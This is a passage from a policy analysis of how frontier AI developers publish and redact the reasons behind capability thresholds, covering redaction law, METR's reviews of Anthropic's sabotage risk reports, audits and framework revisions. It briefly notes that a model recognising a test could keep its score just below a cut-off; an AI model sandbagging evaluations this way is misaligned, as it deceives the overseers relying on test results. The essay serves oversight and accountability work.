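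| Decision | The developer used the high estimates and set the threshold one level lower, where a person still directs the model; it rejected the argument about automated defences because it had no data on how many firms use them |

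## Deciding which details are too hazardous to publish

In a qualitative rationale, the developer argues that a model at the threshold would remove the obstacle that now stops a certain kind of person from causing the harm. Publishing that argument can help such a person learn which of many difficulties matters most, something they might otherwise discover only by failing, and what kind of help to ask a model for. They may also be able to infer what the developer monitors for.

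Developers routinely produce hazardous details when they model risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), risk-modelling scenarios identify the tasks an attacker would perform, the abilities they would exploit and the other tools they would use. Developers need this detail to design tests and safeguards, but an attacker could use the same document as a plan.

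The hazard depends on the level of detail and on the field. Anthropic's row on novel weapons describes the main barrier in one general phrase, so an attacker would learn little from it. The routes of common cybercrime are well known, so Anterola and colleagues could publish figures for each. Software makers can also fix a flaw once they hear of it, whereas a gap in the defences against a biological weapon might stay open for years. Even a passage of only public facts can be hazardous, because it saves an attacker the work of finding out which facts matter.

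### Four motives for withholding

Developers withhold passages to protect public safety, security, and commercial secrets, and to keep tests valid. Readers need to know the reason for each omission, because some reasons expire sooner than others.

A developer may withhold a passage for public safety if it would help someone cause the harm that the threshold guards against. This motive can last for decades if the obstacle that the passage would help someone overcome lasts that long. A developer may also withhold a passage for security if it would help someone steal the model or get around its safeguards, but this motive lapses once the developer replaces the measure in question. Test questions that appear online can end up in the training data of a later model, which may then score well from memory, so a developer may withhold them until it retires the test. Commercial secrecy protects a company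 from its rivals and has nothing to do with how dangerous a passage is. The reasons for a threshold concern attackers and harm more than how a company builds its models, so they should seldom contain much that a rival could use.

A developer may have several reasons to withhold the same passage. A test question about a weapon may be hazardous, useful only while it stays secret, and expensive to write. The developer should then state all three reasons, because a phrase such as "for safety and confidentiality reasons" lets a company pass off a commercial secret as a danger to the public.

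Companies may also want to leave out a passage because it is embarrassing or legally awkward, for instance because the evidence is thin or two advisers objected. None of the four motives covers this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, accepts that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but treats that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

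### The less sensitive parts of a rationale

The harm and the risk tolerance are the safest parts to publish. Such figures don't help an attacker, and governments already publish similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum also thinks that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse", and people can't discuss a figure they haven't seen.

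A developer that published a probability for each route to a biological attack would in effect be ranking the routes, so there is a case for withholding that breakdown. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish severity and probability scores for their risk models, and found none that did. In biology, a company could publish one probability range for the whole field, which would let readers compare the estimate with its risk tolerance without revealing which route looks most promising.

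Companies already publish the type of attacker their thresholds assume. All six of the biological thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025 mention one, and Microsoft's distinguish between experts with PhD-level education, people with some scientific education, and people with little skill. Readers need this information to judge whether the threshold suits those attackers. The case for withholding is stronger when the profile is exact, because a reader could learn from a budget, a headcount and a number of months how little would be enough for an attack. Rounded figures, like the "millions of dollars" in Anthropic's footnotes, still convey the scale.

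Publishing the method, including how the developer built its risk model, questioned its experts and combined their answers, lets more people find mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) observes that several developers already share many details of their tests with particular organisations, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A developer may need to withhold the completed risk model, but it can publish the number of stages, the rule for combining them and the overall range without naming the stages. Techniques for drawing out everything a model can do are harder to handle, since testers and misusers want the same ones. The developer could publish how many hours and how much computing power the testers spent, and describe the techniques only by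 type.

Most of the consultation record can be public too, except the names of advisers who need anonymity. But the record can accidentally reveal the obstacle. If six of eight advisers work in the same narrow speciality, a reader can guess what the developer is worried about, and the exact question the developer asked them may state it outright. Describing the advisers by broad field and paraphrasing the question would avoid both problems, but would make it harder for a reader to judge whether the developer asked the right people.

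### Cut-offs and test questions

Publishing the exact evaluation cut-off and the questions behind it can make the test less valid. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, gives the most detailed guidance on how to disclose them. Its first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria, and the team consulted 23 outside experts on it. It assesses the quality of the reporting, not the tests themselves.

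STREAM asks a developer to justify its cut-offs. At a minimum, the developer must state in its report whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability of concern. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as evidence either way, justify them briefly (for instance by comparison with human experts), and state whether it set them before or after running the test. If it interprets the scores differently from the test's designers, it should disclose that too.

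In the standard's invented example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the test is probably much easier than the real work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and leads to more testing. The main doubt stated in the example is that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. Readers can see why the cutoff is 60%, and could object that undergraduates are the wrong comparison, without learning anything useful about a weapon.

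This justifies the cut-off but not the capability threshold behind it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the STREAM standard even if its risk assessment is highly flawed. STREAM also gives no credit for information published elsewhere, so a developer that explains a cut-off in its safety framework must repeat the explanation in each model's report.

Developers have a reasonable case for withholding a cut-off score before a test. A published cut-off might reach a later model through its training data, and a model that recognised the test could in principle keep its score just below the cut-off. The developer can deal with this by registering the cut-off with an outside body before the test, as in STREAM's example, and publishing it afterwards. Without the cut-off, readers can't tell whether the developer changed it after seeing the result.

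Under STREAM, a developer should publish at least one sample test question with an answer. Full credit also requires stating whether the sample is typical. The developer may redact major parts of the sample if the rest still shows how complex the task is. In the standard's redacted sample, markers show what kind of material is missing and, for longer gaps, roughly how many words were removed. The last line places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A developer could mark gaps the same way throughout a rationale.

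STREAM doesn't penalise a company for leaving out sensitive information, provided the report confirms that an independent party has received it and includes a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues' examples of hazardous information are details of how to acquire such weapons, details of how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and "not widely known" details about specific pathogens. That last test is stricter than whether the information is public, because many facts that anyone could look up are known only to specialists.

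### Scenarios, and what xAI published

The scenario is usually the most sensitive part because it contains the order of the steps toward harm and the reasons people fail at them. But an outsider who can see the full scenario may notice a route the developer missed, and hospitals or regulators could use it to prepare.

SaferAI recommends publishing scenarios with redactions. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Under one criterion, a company should publish a risk model for every danger it covers, "with potentially dangerous information redacted". It should also publish the risk models it decided not to prioritise, its method, the experts involved and a list of scenarios. The criterion doesn't define which information is dangerous, so each company has to decide for itself.

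Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal paths, and they scored highest on risk modelling, with 41% and 31%. Meta works backwards from an outcome. The two biological scenarios that the Frontier Model Forum reproduces mention only the group's size and skill and the general kind of work it would become able to do. xAI's framework of August 2025 goes further, describing in five concrete steps how AI could help someone design a chemical or biological weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the industry's leading practice.

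Another developer should be careful about relying on the label "leading practice." The study applies it to the highest-scoring provision any company has adopted, and its scores record whether a framework contains something, not how well the company did it. The discussion of xAI's scenario does not consider what an attacker might learn from the five steps. The steps may be general enough to be harmless, but the label isn't evidence of that.

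xAI's disclosure also explains less than it might seem to. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version left them out. Grok 4, which xAI released a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. xAI therefore published the part of a rationale that needs the most care, without the levels that it could have helped to explain. A reader of the final framework can see how xAI thinks a disaster might happen but not how capable a model would have to be before the company acted on it.

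### What a developer must say about a redaction

Under California's SB 53, approved on 29 September 2025, a developer may redact a published document only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) says the developer must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction and keep the unredacted material for five years. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, gives a shorter list of grounds that omits public safety, the ground most relevant to a threshold rationale. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to describe and justify redactions.

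The statute requires the developer to describe the "character" of a redaction, which should rule out an unexplained black bar, since the reader has to learn what kind of material is missing. The description has to go only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. This limit is sensible, because a careless note could reveal the secret, but it also lets the developer decide how vague the note can be.

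Commercial secrets are harder to handle when they belong to someone else. For example, a rationale may draw on a testing company's question bank that the developer has agreed to keep confidential. Martinez, in a law-review article, points out that SB 53 allows trade-secret redactions only for the developer's own secrets. The developer might argue that it has to redact other people's secrets to comply with federal or state law, but it is uncertain what justification would be enough. It would be safer for the developer to agree in advance with advisers and test suppliers on what it may publish.

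Under Measure 10.2 of the EU Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, a signatory that has to publish a summary of its framework may remove material to avoid weakening its safeguards or to protect sensitive commercial information. The measure doesn't require the signatory to mark a removal, describe it or give a reason.

| | SB 53 | EU Code, Measure 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | A stated ground, as is US national security | Not a separate ground; covers material that would weaken safeguards |
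| Security | A stated ground | Covers material that would weaken security measures |
| Integrity of tests | Not stated; the developer would have to argue that a spoiled test endangers the public or that the test is a trade secret | Not stated; the signatory would have to argue that a spoiled test weakens its safeguards |
| Commercial secrecy | The developer's own trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information, which is probably wider |
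| What the public must learn | The character and justification of the redaction | Nothing specific |
| Where the full text stays | With the developer, for five years | With the developer and the AI Office |

The Code's wording leaves a small gap, because the measure gives no obvious ground for removing details that may help an attacker but don't weaken the developer's safeguards, such as how an attack works. A signatory could reply that it has to publish only what is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and that publishing a hazardous detail does neither.

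A larger weakness of both sets of rules is that a developer can leave its reasons for a level out of the public document, so it has nothing to redact and doesn't have to add a note. A reader of an EU summary can't tell whether the company cut a sentence because it was dangerous or to save space. A developer that publishes its reasons with marked gaps is therefore more open than one that leaves its reasons out, although it may look more secretive.

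### A test for each passage

A developer can ask the following questions about each passage in a rationale. Someone who knows the field should answer the first three, because a policy writer may not recognise which details matter.

1. Who could misuse this passage, and what could they do sooner or better because of it? If the reviewer can't answer, publish the passage.
2. How much of this would such a person find easily already? A selection or ranking of public facts counts as new information.
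3. What could a reader work out by combining the passage with the rest of the rationale, the reports on individual models and the list of advisers?
4. Would more general wording keep the argument and remove the help? If so, publish that wording.
5. Which of the four motives justifies removing the rest, and when will it lapse?
6. Does the remaining text still give the real reason for the threshold?

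The fourth question will probably settle most cases. It also fits SB 53, since a developer hardly needs to remove a whole passage if a general version would do. The sixth matters because a developer might replace a hazardous reason with a harmless one that played no part in the decision. Leaving the reason out is a redaction, but giving a false one could violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

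If the reviewers can't agree, the developer has some reason to withhold the passage at first, because it can publish later but can't undo publication. This reason is weaker if the developer is already releasing models under the threshold, because outsiders then lose the chance to correct a mistake while it still matters. The developer should set a date for reviewing the decision.

Here is an invented passage from a rationale for a chemical and biological threshold. The first column describes the full version only in general terms.

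| Full version | Public version | Motive for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the attackers, with their number, budget and time | "We are concerned about small groups with modest funds and no specialist training." | Public safety |
| Names the obstacle that stops most such groups and explains why it is harder than the others | "One obstacle stops most of these groups before any other does." | Public safety |
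| Describes the help that a model at the threshold would give and where a weaker model fails | "A model at the threshold would remove this obstacle. Weaker models help with other parts of the work but leave it in place." | Public safety |
| Gives the advisers' specialities and names the obstacle that two of them consider more important | "Six of our eight advisers agreed. Two think another obstacle matters more and would set the threshold lower, because models may remove that one sooner." | Public safety |
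| Gives the score that the developer treats as a warning | "We registered a cut-off with an outside body before testing and will publish it with the results." | Integrity of the test |

The developer would print this note beside the public version:

> We removed about 180 words that name two obstacles, describe the help that would overcome them, and give the attackers' resources and our advisers' specialities. We did this for public safety, because together these details would show an attacker where to concentrate. We are also withholding the numerical cut-off until the test is over, to keep the test valid. We removed nothing for commercial reasons. An outside reviewer has read the full text. We will reconsider these redactions in twelve months.

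The note describes what kind of material each redaction removed, how long the redaction is, and why it was made. It doesn't reveal how the two obstacles relate to each other or which parts of the work weaker models already help with. Someone who reads only the public version still learns what kind of attacker the developer had in mind, why it set the threshold above weaker models, and that a quarter of its advisers wanted a lower one. That reader could reasonably ask why the developer overruled those two advisers, and the developer could answer in general terms.

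A biologist who knew that the obstacle was easier to overcome than the developer believes could not find the mistake. The developer could reduce this loss of scrutiny by naming the obstacle's broad class, as Anthropic did, if the answers to the first three questions allow it. Otherwise, only people who have read the full text can challenge the rationale's central claim.

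## Having outsiders check the parts that are withheld

Readers of a redacted rationale have to rely on someone who has read the full version. That person may work for a regulator, a government testing institute, a reviewer the company invited, an auditor the law obliges it to hire, or an evaluator based inside the company. How much their approval is worth depends on who chose them, what they could read, whether they could publish a disagreement, and who paid. Four arrangements have terms detailed enough to compare:

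| Arrangement and version | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Can the reviewer publish a disagreement? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, under the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 | The law | The unredacted framework and the report on each model | Confidentiality rules limit what it can publish | The public |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, October 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic | Unredacted or supplementary documents, and answers to questions | Yes, but Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews | The reviews don't say |
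| Outside reviewers under Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The full risk report, except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights prevent it | Yes, without disclosing confidential information | Not specified, but reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Through a public summary and a redacted report | The developer, and the fee can't depend on the result |

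### Regulators and government testers

The AI Office is the only reader in the table that a company can't choose, and its copy of the framework should include a justification of every risk tier. American states receive less. Under Illinois's law, large developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The agency would see the reasons for a threshold only if the developer included them in a summary. Like California, Illinois also requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, so an investigator could presumably ask for the full text later.

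An executive order of June 2026 set up what Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework focused on cybersecurity and national security. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of federal access to models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. With early access, government testers can measure what a model does and may conclude that it has crossed a threshold. To judge whether the threshold is well chosen, they would also need the company's risk model and the record of its decision.

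### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and described the terms of its access, so its reviews are a useful public record of how such a check works. The reports it reviewed cover particular models, not the policy in which Anthropic sets its thresholds, but a developer could have its reasons for a threshold reviewed in the same way.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (28 October 2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. A small METR team began work on 20 August with redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also received an internal review of the report and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold.

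METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm each one. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR can't publish the answers, but to test them it arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. When METR published, it had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is sound because employees who haven't seen the official answers can't simply repeat them.

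METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. On one point, a request for detail prompted Anthropic to investigate further and find that its first answer might have been wrong. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. But METR couldn't directly verify some of what Anthropic told it, such as estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into one model than another.

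Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were right, whether they fairly balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's own disagreements. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses the same four criteria. METR found the 2025 redactions small, accurately marked and justified on balance. It valued the marking because this let it assure the public that the redactions didn't affect other parts of the text.

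The second review covered Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR published two versions of the review on 12 March 2026, one for each draft of the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had withheld the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. Readers of the public version couldn't have corrected either label. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

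This kind of check covers only the passages that a company marks as redacted. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published information that it shared only in private correspondence. The section covered by METR's third review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), had no marked redactions but relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A developer that wants a reviewer to vouch for a threshold rationale should therefore ask the reviewer to compare the published version with the developer's internal reasoning as well as with the unredacted text.

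### Whether a reviewer can publish bad news

Anthropic reviewed all three of METR's documents before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. In 2025 the two informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. In 2026 Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it didn't use, although METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR reworded one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and it hopes to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

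In the summary it posted on 8 May 2026, METR (2026) called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate" to show that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%". METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that no reader of the public report could have found. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of the feared automation.

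The terms in Anthropic's July policy are better than the ones METR worked under. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. METR took about a month to do this for the March review and about nine weeks for the one in May.

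The policy requires a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would stop an outside safety researcher from judging the overall risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". That condition also applies to individual models. Anthropic found in November that it had met its AI research threshold, but it did not base that finding on any current model, so it is unclear whether the review requirement has taken effect.

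Since version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's updates page. It had not done so for the August risk report, according to Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The report did include a review by Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a review might catch errors, but Anthropic built and trained the reviewer. METR's outside review of the section on AI research followed in November.

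A reviewer's freedom to publish matters less if companies can withdraw before the review ends. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

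### Whether any reviewer has examined a threshold

METR has examined at least part of the reasoning behind one choice of threshold. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now. METR agreed with the first claim and rated itself "Uncertain" on the second. It pointed out that AI systems might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still set the direction, and that progress could then speed up enormously before full automation, with the dangers Anthropic feared.

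METR was therefore asking whether Anthropic had ruled out the right level. Anthropic's written threshold also covers dramatic acceleration without full automation, so the criticism applies more to the threshold used in the report than to the one in the policy. METR also asked for an explicit argument that automated AI research would become dangerous before other kinds of automated research. Anthropic's decision to test only AI research depends partly on that assumption.

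The March review contains a second example. METR raised a significant issue about two sections of Anthropic's first draft because they didn't clearly set out which abilities a model would need for sabotage, and it wanted testable claims. METR dropped the issue after Anthropic revised the report, which suggests that an outside reviewer can get a company to explain its reasoning more fully.

In both cases the question came up while METR was judging a particular model. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to assess the information, reasoning and claims in its risk reports, which discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold. The instructions neither forbid nor require criticism of the threshold itself.

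Reviewers' expertise also limits what they can check. METR wrote that it lacked the relevant expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Developers have the best reasons to withhold their risk models in these fields, so readers will learn least from the published rationales there. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could give the biological reasoning to biologists.

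### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for ensuring it. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a "self-described policy commitment".

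The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The public will therefore see only the auditor's criticisms that remain in the summary and redacted report.

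The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, reports that the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but because the audit is annual, an auditor may still hope to be rehired, and a developer that dislikes a critical report can look for a more sympathetic auditor the next year.

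### Voluntary schemes and embedded evaluators

California chose a voluntary approach to verification. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the legislative tracking site GovBuddy (2026). The law creates independent verification organisations to assess AI models, under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, whose bill it was, calls the framework flexible and says it starts on 1 January. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The registry could make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultant as an independent auditor.

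The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two sets of standards in an earlier version of SB 813. An AI system would have met the minimum standards by complying with California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards by substantially exceeding those requirements and reflecting emerging best practice. A verifier applying the advanced standards might have been able to assess whether a threshold was sensible. CIO Dive describes the signed law as covering assessments of compliance with state law.

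Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper reports that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor of internal controls would probably ask much the same questions as the Illinois auditor.

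On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. An embedded evaluator could follow a threshold from the first draft, hear who argued for a lower one, and see what the committee rejected. METR's November review, eight weeks after the pledge, still examined a report that the company had already finished. Embedded evaluators' freedom to publish objections to a threshold will depend on the terms each company agrees to, and working beside the same colleagues every day may make it harder for them to remain critical.

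### What a compliance audit misses

The law firm Akerman describes the purpose of the Illinois audit as finding out whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols". Under Anthropic's policy, the annual third-party review that the company commissions focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company can therefore pass both kinds of check even if its threshold is badly chosen.

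The invented developer that worried about gangs breaking into small businesses, for example, would accept $20 million a year in added harm. Suppose it set its threshold at a model that carries out the whole break-in alone, and published no reasons. An auditor confirms that it ran every test on time, that the model scored below the cut-off, and that the right committee approved the release, so the developer passes the audit. Yet by the developer's own high estimate, gangs that direct a weaker model step by step would add $22 million a year in harm. The auditor might have that estimate in the files, but no rule in the framework makes it relevant.

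An auditor can check more if the developer has published its reasons for a threshold, because the auditor can compare those reasons with the files. Suppose the framework states that the developer sets each threshold at the weakest ability whose high estimate exceeds its risk tolerance. An auditor can then open the unredacted risk model, find the $22 million and report that the threshold is in the wrong place. But the auditor can only check the threshold against the developer's own tolerance and method, however high that tolerance is.

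An auditor can't fault a developer for departing from a method it never stated, so the audit adds to the legal reasons for staying vague. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to justify each threshold and auditors to assess the justification. But auditors would then be judging questions on which experts disagree, and two competent auditors might reach opposite conclusions. An auditor could reasonably report that the reasoning is sound but the evidence is weak, much as METR rated Anthropic's reasoning, information and conclusions separately.

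A developer doesn't have to wait for a law. It can commission a review of the threshold before any model comes near it, when the result is less likely to delay a release. The reviewer needs the full rationale, the risk model, the consultation record and the alternatives the developer rejected. The main question is whether a model just below the threshold would keep the risk within the developer's tolerance. In the invented biological example, the developer's note stated only that an outside reviewer had read the full text. A statement by the reviewer could be much more informative:

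> The developer chose us and paid us a fixed fee. We read the full rationale, the risk model and the eight advisers' written answers, but not the minutes of the safety committee. We agree that the obstacle the developer names stops most of these groups. We are less sure that a model just below the threshold would leave that obstacle in place, and we would have set the threshold one level lower. The developer could remove hazardous details from this statement but could not prevent its publication, and it removed nothing.

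## Explaining a change to a threshold

An outside review covers a threshold as it stands on one date, but developers keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Someone comparing two versions can see that a threshold has moved, but without the developer's reasons, they can't tell whether the company has learned something about the danger or has decided to accept more of it.

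The invented developer that worries about break-ins at small businesses illustrates the problem. It uses its high estimates and accepts at most $20 million a year in added harm. It therefore sets its threshold at a model that helps a gang while a person directs each step, an ability it expects to add $22 million. A year later it moves the threshold up a level, to a model that carries out the whole break-in alone. Any one of these decisions could have led it there:

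| What the developer changed | Added harm from a model that a person directs | Why the threshold moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Its evidence: the high estimate of success falls from 3% to 2.8% | 1,400 × 2.8% × $1 million − $20 million = $19.2 million | The harm is now within the $20 million tolerance |
| Its tolerance: it now accepts $25 million a year | Still $22 million | The tolerance is now above the harm |
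| Its margin: it now uses its middle estimates | $16.4 million | The middle estimate was always within the tolerance |

The new framework would contain the same sentence in every case. If the developer lowered its estimate of success, it has learned that gangs succeed less often than it thought. If it raised its tolerance or cut its margin, it has learned nothing new about gangs and has relaxed its standard. It may be able to defend that, but only with an argument about how much risk is worth taking. Stelling and colleagues describe the same difficulty with real frameworks: without a change log or justification, outsiders can't easily tell "legitimate adaptation" from weakening. They add that a stated risk tolerance makes weakening visible. A reader who had seen the $20 million figure would notice the new one even if the developer didn't mention the change.

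### Google DeepMind's revision of 2025

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two critical levels for cyber. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had only the one based on harm "at severe scale". In version 3.0, the company also changed its level for AI that speeds up AI research, dropping the earlier example of a doubling of the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024.

The missing example probably matters more to a tester than the merged cyber levels. It specified a doubling and a dated period to compare against, so an outsider could try to measure it. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar threshold for automated AI research, which involves quantifying AI progress, establishing a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. Without the example, Google DeepMind decides for itself how much acceleration counts and which period to compare it with.

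Google DeepMind may have had a good reason to remove the number. Progress might double because companies bought more computing power, and the threshold would then apply even though no AI system had automated anything. But Google DeepMind could have kept the number and added a condition about the cause, as Anthropic has done in its current policy. Merging the two cyber levels may also be defensible, for instance if they called for the same safeguards.

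At the time, Google DeepMind said only that it had sharpened its definitions. That could explain merging the cyber levels, but removing a number makes a definition less sharp. A blog post from the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, a weak source, quotes another reason that appears to be for the same update, "lessons learned from implementing previous versions". A company could give that reason for any revision, whether it tightened or loosened its framework. Stelling and colleagues concluded that some companies' commitments "appear to have weakened over time, without clear justification".

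The next revision, version 3.1 from April 2026, kept the single critical level for cyber and added the lower Tracked Capability Levels. The company could clarify in one sentence whether this new tier corrects the earlier merger or is unrelated to it.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic explained its largest change at length. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. The current text, *Version 3.4* (2026), still describes the old promise fairly, noting that it applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It then gives the collective action argument against pausing alone while others continue.

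Anthropic also admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so its argument depends on a forecast about rivals, for which the policy gives no evidence. Still, critics know exactly which claim to dispute. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, though it worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, describing weakened pause commitments at Anthropic and three other companies as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

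The same rewrite removed at least one other item with much less explanation. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a capability that could pose serious risks, but described the threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving that question, and the primary text supports this. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no row for cyber, and cyberattacks do not appear in the changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4.

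Anthropic seems to have dropped a threshold for AI research at the same time. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the AI research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the entry-level threshold for its newest model was becoming harder. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. Version 3.4 has only the higher level, and no entry after version 3.0 records the removal of the lower one, so version 3.0 presumably removed it.

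Anthropic may have moved the protection to its new Risk Reports. Under the old policy, the company had to write a case about the risks of misaligned behaviour when a model crossed the entry-level threshold. The Risk Reports cover those risks without waiting for a model to cross that threshold. But readers have to piece this together from several documents, and the timing makes it easy to suspect that Anthropic removed the threshold because a model was about to cross it.

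Being open about the pause commitment does not excuse this. Readers who see a long explanation of one change may assume that it covers the whole revision and be less likely to look for others. Anthropic also promises in its policy to record the differences from the previous version in the changelog. The entry for version 3.0 calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to Anthropic's announcement of it. As of 26 May 2026, the company's updates page had redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could publish a short list of the old thresholds with a note on what happened to each.

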